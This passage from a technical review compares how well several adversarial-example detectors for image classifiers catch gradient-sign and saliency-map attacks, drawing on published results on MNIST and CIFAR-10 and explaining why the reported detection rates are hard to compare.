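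Clipping removes few of the changes made to colour pictures. If the changes are unrelated to the picture and to each other, the total rises by about four times the square of their L2 size for either attack. The average L2 sizes that Xu and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 give a rise of about 3 for the gradient-sign attack and about 100 for the saliency-map attack.

Other statistics built from the same differences could reverse the ranking. *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses a method developed to find messages hidden in pictures. The method counts how often each sequence of three successive differences occurs, including only differences from −3 to 3 brightness levels. That gives 7³ = 343 sequences, counted once for horizontal and vertical directions and once for diagonals, for a total of 686 features.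 A gradient-sign step of one level changes many small differences by 2, so it should disturb these counts across the whole picture. A pixel that the saliency-map attack sets to full brightness usually differs from its neighbours by far more than 3 levels, so the counts leave out the differences that dominate the sum of squares.

### Feature squeezing

Feature squeezing, the detector that Xu and colleagues proposed in 2017, compares the network's output for an image with its output for a copy that has fewer shades of colour or has been slightly smoothed. An ordinary image is still recognisable after these changes, so the two outputs should be similar. An adversarial perturbation often depends on details that the changes remove, so the outputs for an attacked image often differ.

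One way to simplify an image is to reduce its colour depth, the number of brightness levels. At a depth of 1 bit, every value below 0.5 becomes 0 and every value above it becomes 1. This restores a black pixel that a gradient-sign step has raised to 0.3, but not one that the saliency-map attack has turned white.

A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value in a small window, does better against isolated pixels. If a 3×3 window has one white pixel and eight black ones, the middle value is black, so the white pixel disappears. Averaging would leave a grey smudge.

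The detector adds up how much each class probability changes. If "cat" falls from 0.9 to 0.2 and "dog" rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, out of a maximum of 2. A joint detector tries several simplifications and keeps the highest score. Xu and colleagues chose the thresholds using only ordinary images, so the detector didn't need examples of either attack.

They tested it on the images from their timing experiments, with the same two choices of target for the saliency-map attack. The gradient-sign step was 0.302 on MNIST and 0.016 (about 4 levels out of 255) on CIFAR-10. The table gives detection rates for successful attacks. Non-local smoothing, in the second-to-last row, replaces each patch of the image with an average of similar patches nearby.

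| Images | Simplification | Gradient-sign | Saliency-map, next class | Saliency-map, least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-bit colour | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST | 2×2 median filter | 73.1% | 93.8% | 100% |
| MNIST | Joint | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit colour | 0% | 4.1% | 3.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2×2 median filter | 18.8% | 83.7% | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Non-local smoothing | 12.5% | 28.6% | 17.3% |
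| CIFAR-10 | Joint | 20.8% | 83.7% | 88.5% |

The joint detector's false positive rate was 4.0% on MNIST and 4.9% on CIFAR-10. It detected every successful attack of either kind on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it detected the saliency-map attack about four times as often as the gradient-sign attack. The CIFAR-10 result is the opposite of what one would expect from the common summary.

The samples were small because half of the images were used to tune the detector and failed attacks were excluded. The published rates are consistent with totals of 26 digits and 48 CIFAR-10 colour pictures for the gradient-sign attack. Even if the detector caught all 26 digits, its true detection rate could be as low as 89%. On CIFAR-10, it caught 10 of 48 gradient-sign images and 41 of 49 saliency-map images that targeted the next class, a difference much too large to be chance.

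1-bit colour leaves the saliency-map attack's white pixels in place on digits, but it still exposes the attack, probably because the detection threshold is so low. Ordinary digits hardly change when rounded to black and white, so a score of 0.0005 was enough to flag an image. The saliency-map digits had an average confidence of only about 75%, compared with more than 99% for ordinary digits, and when confidence is that low, rounding will usually change the network's probabilities by at least 0.0005. On CIFAR-10 the joint threshold was 1.14, so 57% of the probability has to move to other classes before an image is flagged.

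The median filter also undid most of the saliency-map attacks on colour pictures. After filtering, the network classified 84% or 76% of them correctly, depending on the target, compared with 38% of the gradient-sign pictures.

Xu and colleagues were surprised by the poor result for the gradient-sign attack. They suspected that its perturbations were too large, since their simplifications work best against small ones. Repeated gradient-sign steps fit this explanation, because their largest change was half as big and the detection rate was 55%. But size can't be the only reason, because the joint detector caught at least 98% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack, which made slightly larger changes than the repeated steps.

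Rounding adds noise to a gradient-sign perturbation on a colour picture but does not remove it. The pixels of a digit mostly start at 0 or 1 and round back to where they were, whereas colour values are spread over the whole range. At 5 bits the brightness levels are about 0.032 apart, so a step of 0.016 pushes roughly half of the pixels in a colour picture over a rounding boundary. Each of those moves by a full 0.032, which keeps the average change at 0.016.

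### Reading the network's internal activations

A detector can also use the network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. For each class, Miller and colleagues fitted a statistical model of the activations that ordinary training images produce. If an attack makes the network classify a 3 as an 8, the activations should be unusual for an 8 and too typical of another digit, probably a 3.

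The detector compares two sets of probabilities for those two classes. The first, P, comes from the statistical models, and the second, Q, comes from the network's output. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions disagree:

D = P₈·log(P₈/Q₈) + P₃·log(P₃/Q₃)

Suppose the network gives 0.99 to "8" and 0.01 to "3". If the probabilities estimated from the activations are 0.98 and 0.02, the score is about 0.004. If they are 0.4 and 0.6, it is about 2.1.

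Miller and colleagues improved this by taking the highest score over several layers and giving more weight to pairs of classes that the network rarely confuses. They also built a local version that models activations two at a time. A model of a whole layer can miss a few unusual activations, which matters for an attack that changes only a few pixels.

Most of the results are AUC values. AUC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen adversarial image a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A useless detector has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. AUC covers every threshold, so it doesn't depend on one choice of false positive rate.

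| Images | Detector | Gradient-sign | Saliency-map |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Whole layers | 0.989 | 0.940 |
| MNIST | Pairs of activations | – | 0.989 |
| MNIST, noisy | Whole layers | 0.955 | 0.896 |
| MNIST, noisy | Pairs of activations | – | 0.933 |
| CIFAR-10 | Whole layers | 0.924 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Pairs of activations | 0.927 | – |

The saliency-map attack was harder to detect than the gradient-sign attack when the detector used whole layers. Using pairs of activations instead raised the detector's AUC on the saliency-map attack to match its AUC on the gradient-sign attack, so the difference depended more on the detector than on the attack.

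An even simpler test, counting the white regions in an image, supports this. Most digits form a single connected white region, while the saliency-map attack scatters white specks around it. The count detected the saliency-map attack on digits with an AUC of 0.97, better than the whole-layer detector. It would be of little use on colour photographs.

In the noisy experiments, Miller and colleagues added random noise to the ordinary digits, matching the mean and variance of the attack's changes. All the AUCs fell, so the detectors' success on MNIST comes partly from its clean ordinary images, which make any disturbance stand out.

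They also varied how many pixels the saliency-map attack could change in the digit images. The AUC of the local version was above 0.98 whenever the attack changed at least 5% of the pixels on average. Weaker attacks were harder to detect but also failed more often.

On CIFAR-10, they compared their detector with one that blurs the image and checks whether the classification changes. Blurring did nearly as well against the gradient-sign attack but was the worst of three methods against the saliency-map attack. This contrasts with the results for median filtering, perhaps because ordinary blurring spreads a bright pixel over its neighbours, whereas a median filter discards it.

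### Training the network to make attacks stand out

Pang, Du and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*, trained the network with reverse cross-entropy, which makes it spread probability evenly among the incorrect classes. Ordinary training rewards a high score for the correct class, regardless of how the remaining probability is divided.

With ten classes, the method first trains the network to give the correct class a probability of 0 and each of the other nine a probability of 1/9. It then flips the sign of the raw scores before the softmax, so the correct class has the highest score and the nine wrong classes are roughly level. An attack that pushes an image towards one wrong class disturbs this balance. The method barely affected accuracy, with an error rate on CIFAR-10 of 7.02%, compared with 7.13% after ordinary training.

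The detector measures density, which is the average similarity between the image's activations in the last hidden layer and those of training images from the predicted class. It computes similarity with the same kind of Gaussian kernel as the statistical test in the previous section. A low average means that the image is unlike the training images of the class the network has chosen. Pang and colleagues also tried flagging images that the network classified with low confidence. The AUCs below cover only images that the network classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it.

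| Training | Detection score | MNIST, gradient-sign | MNIST, saliency-map | CIFAR-10, gradient-sign | CIFAR-10, saliency-map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Confidence | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.715 | 0.992 |
| Ordinary | Density | 0.988 | 0.977 | 0.997 | 0.858 |
| Reverse cross-entropy | Confidence | 0.988 | 1.000 | 0.926 | 0.995 |
| Reverse cross-entropy | Density | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.954 |

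On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, confidence separates saliency-map pictures from ordinary ones almost perfectly but does poorly on gradient-sign pictures, while density does well on gradient-sign pictures and poorly on saliency-map ones. This comparison, which uses the same network and attacks in both rows, is the clearest evidence that neither attack is inherently easier to detect.

The confidence result arises because the saliency-map attack stops as soon as the network switches to the target class, when its confidence is usually still low. In Xu and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the network's average confidence was 40% to 43% on saliency-map pictures, 85% on gradient-sign pictures and 92% on ordinary ones. The density result is harder to explain. Changing every pixel may push the activations into a region where no training image falls, while a few targeted changes may bring them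 closer to the chosen class.

Reverse cross-entropy narrowed the gap between the attacks on both scores. It greatly improved the weak results, though the best density result fell from 0.997 to 0.980.

### Disagreement between two models

Two networks with different designs tend to make different mistakes on the same adversarial image. *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch* (Monteiro, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2018) used this to detect attacks. Each image went to two networks, and their combined 20 class probabilities went to a separate classifier trained to tell attacks from ordinary images. The pair was a convolutional network and a fully connected one for digits, and VGG16 and ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10. Each attack targeted only one network in the pair.

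The researchers gradually increased the strength of each attack and stopped at the classifier's first mistake. This makes the comparison fairer than using a fixed step size, because each attack then uses close to the smallest change that works. The detection rate on MNIST was 93% for both attacks. On CIFAR-10 it was 93% for the gradient-sign attack and 97% for the saliency-map attack.

The four-point difference in detection rate may only reflect a looser threshold for the saliency-map attack. The detector's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93% for both attacks, and about half of the images were adversarial. If the detection rates and accuracies come from the same tests, the false positive rate was about 7% for the gradient-sign attack and 11% for the saliency-map attack.

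Monteiro and colleagues compare their detector with feature squeezing, listing detection rates of 93% and 20.8% respectively for the gradient-sign attack on CIFAR-10. These rates are not directly comparable, because the feature squeezing figure comes from an earlier paper that used a different network, a different step size and a lower false positive rate.

### Similar changes, different detection rates

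*Impact of White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Podder and Ghosh, states that the saliency-map attack changes as few pixels as possible, "thus making the alterations less detectable". The paper measures image quality and the network's performance, but doesn't test this claim with a detector. The quality scores don't clearly favour either attack. On digits, the saliency-map attack did slightly better on two scores and slightly worse on a third, while its SSIM fell within the range for the gradient-sign attack.

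In 2024, Puccetti and colleagues ran 12 attacks with many settings on 100 CIFAR-10 images and two networks. They measured each change to an image in 12 ways and recorded whether two detectors, feature squeezing and MagNet, flagged the result. MagNet uses a network to rebuild the image from a compressed version and flags the input if the rebuilt image differs too much from it.

They then trained a program to predict from the 12 measurements whether a detector would catch an image. They trained it on one attack and tested it on another. This worked well for two closely related attacks, but for most pairs the measurements said little. Their grouping of attacks by image changes put the gradient-sign attack together with BIM and PGD, its two repeated-step relatives, yet the detection rates in this group were very different:

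| Attack | MagNet | Feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-sign, one step | 5.7% | 4.0% |
| BIM | 63.0% | 65% |
| PGD | 99% | 100% |
| Saliency-map | 21.1% | 30.5% |

The false positive rate was about 2%. Both detectors caught the saliency-map attack more often than the gradient-sign attack, but neither caught many of its images. Some of the spread in detection rates comes from the settings, since the gradient-sign steps ranged from 0.001 to 0.01 while the PGD steps went up to 10. The table therefore doesn't show that PGD is easier to detect at equal strength.

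The two example images whose sizes appear earlier show the same thing without relying on averages. Feature squeezing caught the saliency-map example but missed the gradient-sign one, whose L2 size was nearly four times as large, and MagNet missed both. The saliency-map change was concentrated in a few places, which evidently affected feature squeezing's result more than L2 size did. Puccetti and colleagues conclude that leaving attacks out of a test is risky, even when they seem to alter images in similar ways.

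### Detectors from 2025

Recent studies that include both attacks still differ on which is easier to detect. *From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025) reports detecting more than 99% of saliency-map images and more than 98% of gradient-sign images on CIFAR-10, at a false positive rate of 1%. This difference is too small to matter much in practice.

*Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) describes a detector that caught more than 90% of saliency-map images and between 75% and 90% of gradient-sign images. The detector did worse against an attack that changes a single pixel, so its success with the saliency-map attack doesn't extend to every attack that changes few pixels.

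*NCCR* (2025) found the saliency-map attack harder to detect than the others it tested, and attributes this to the small number of changed pixels. On MNIST, its detector's AUC for the saliency-map attack was 0.954 after training on that attack and 0.922 after training on the gradient-sign attack. Two older detectors in the same comparison reached 0.994 and 0.998, so the small number of changed pixels is a problem for this detector in particular.

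Many new studies leave out the saliency-map attack. *FeatureLens* (2025) tests the gradient-sign attack and three others. *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison* (2025) also tests the gradient-sign attack, but describes the saliency-map attack as needing a lot of time and memory. These demands limit the evidence on whether the saliency-map attack is easy to detect.

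### Why the rates are hard to compare

Step size probably distorts these comparisons the most. In Xu and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10, the saliency-map perturbations had an average L2 size nearly six times that of the gradient-sign perturbations. Monteiro and colleagues, also using CIFAR-10, increased each attack only as far as necessary. Their average squared errors imply L2 sizes of roughly 0.8 for the saliency-map attack and 2.4 for the gradient-sign attack, which reverses the order.

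Miller and colleagues' version of the gradient-sign attack aims at a chosen class and uses steps of 0.0005 on digits and 0.001 on colour pictures. It reached its target for nearly every digit, which a single step of that size could hardly do, so they presumably repeated the step many times. Their results therefore apply more to repeated gradient-sign attacks than to the original single-step attack.

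Failed attacks can also distort the comparison. In Xu and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, the gradient-sign attack succeeded 46% of the time, and the saliency-map attack aimed at the next class succeeded 71% of the time. The joint detector caught all the successful attacks of both kinds but only about 20% of failed attacks overall. If that 20% applied equally to both attacks, counting every attempt would give detection rates of 57% for the gradient-sign attack and 77% for the saliency-map attack, a difference due entirely to how often the attacks failed. Monteiro and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing each failed attack with the original image, labelled as clean.

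The false positive rate also has a large effect on detection. When Xu and colleagues lowered it from 4.0% to 0.4% on MNIST, feature squeezing caught 79% of successful attacks instead of 98%. On CIFAR-10, lowering it from 4.9% to 1.3% reduced detection from 85% to 62%. These averages cover all the attacks they tested. The false positive rate is probably one reason Puccetti and colleagues got much lower detection rates from the same method.

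Some detectors also have the advantage of being trained on the same attack they are tested on. *FeatureLens* reached 97.8% accuracy on the gradient-sign attack this way, but its comparison across different attacks leaves out the matching pairs because they would inflate the results. Monteiro and colleagues report that their detector usually stayed above 90% accuracy on attacks it hadn't seen, whereas Grosse and colleagues got a detection rate of only 9.63% when they trained on the gradient-sign attack and tested on the saliency-map attack. Miller and colleagues' detector and feature squeezing avoid the issue because they learn only from ordinary images.

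Nearly all of these rates also assume an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, and many early detectors failed against attackers who did.
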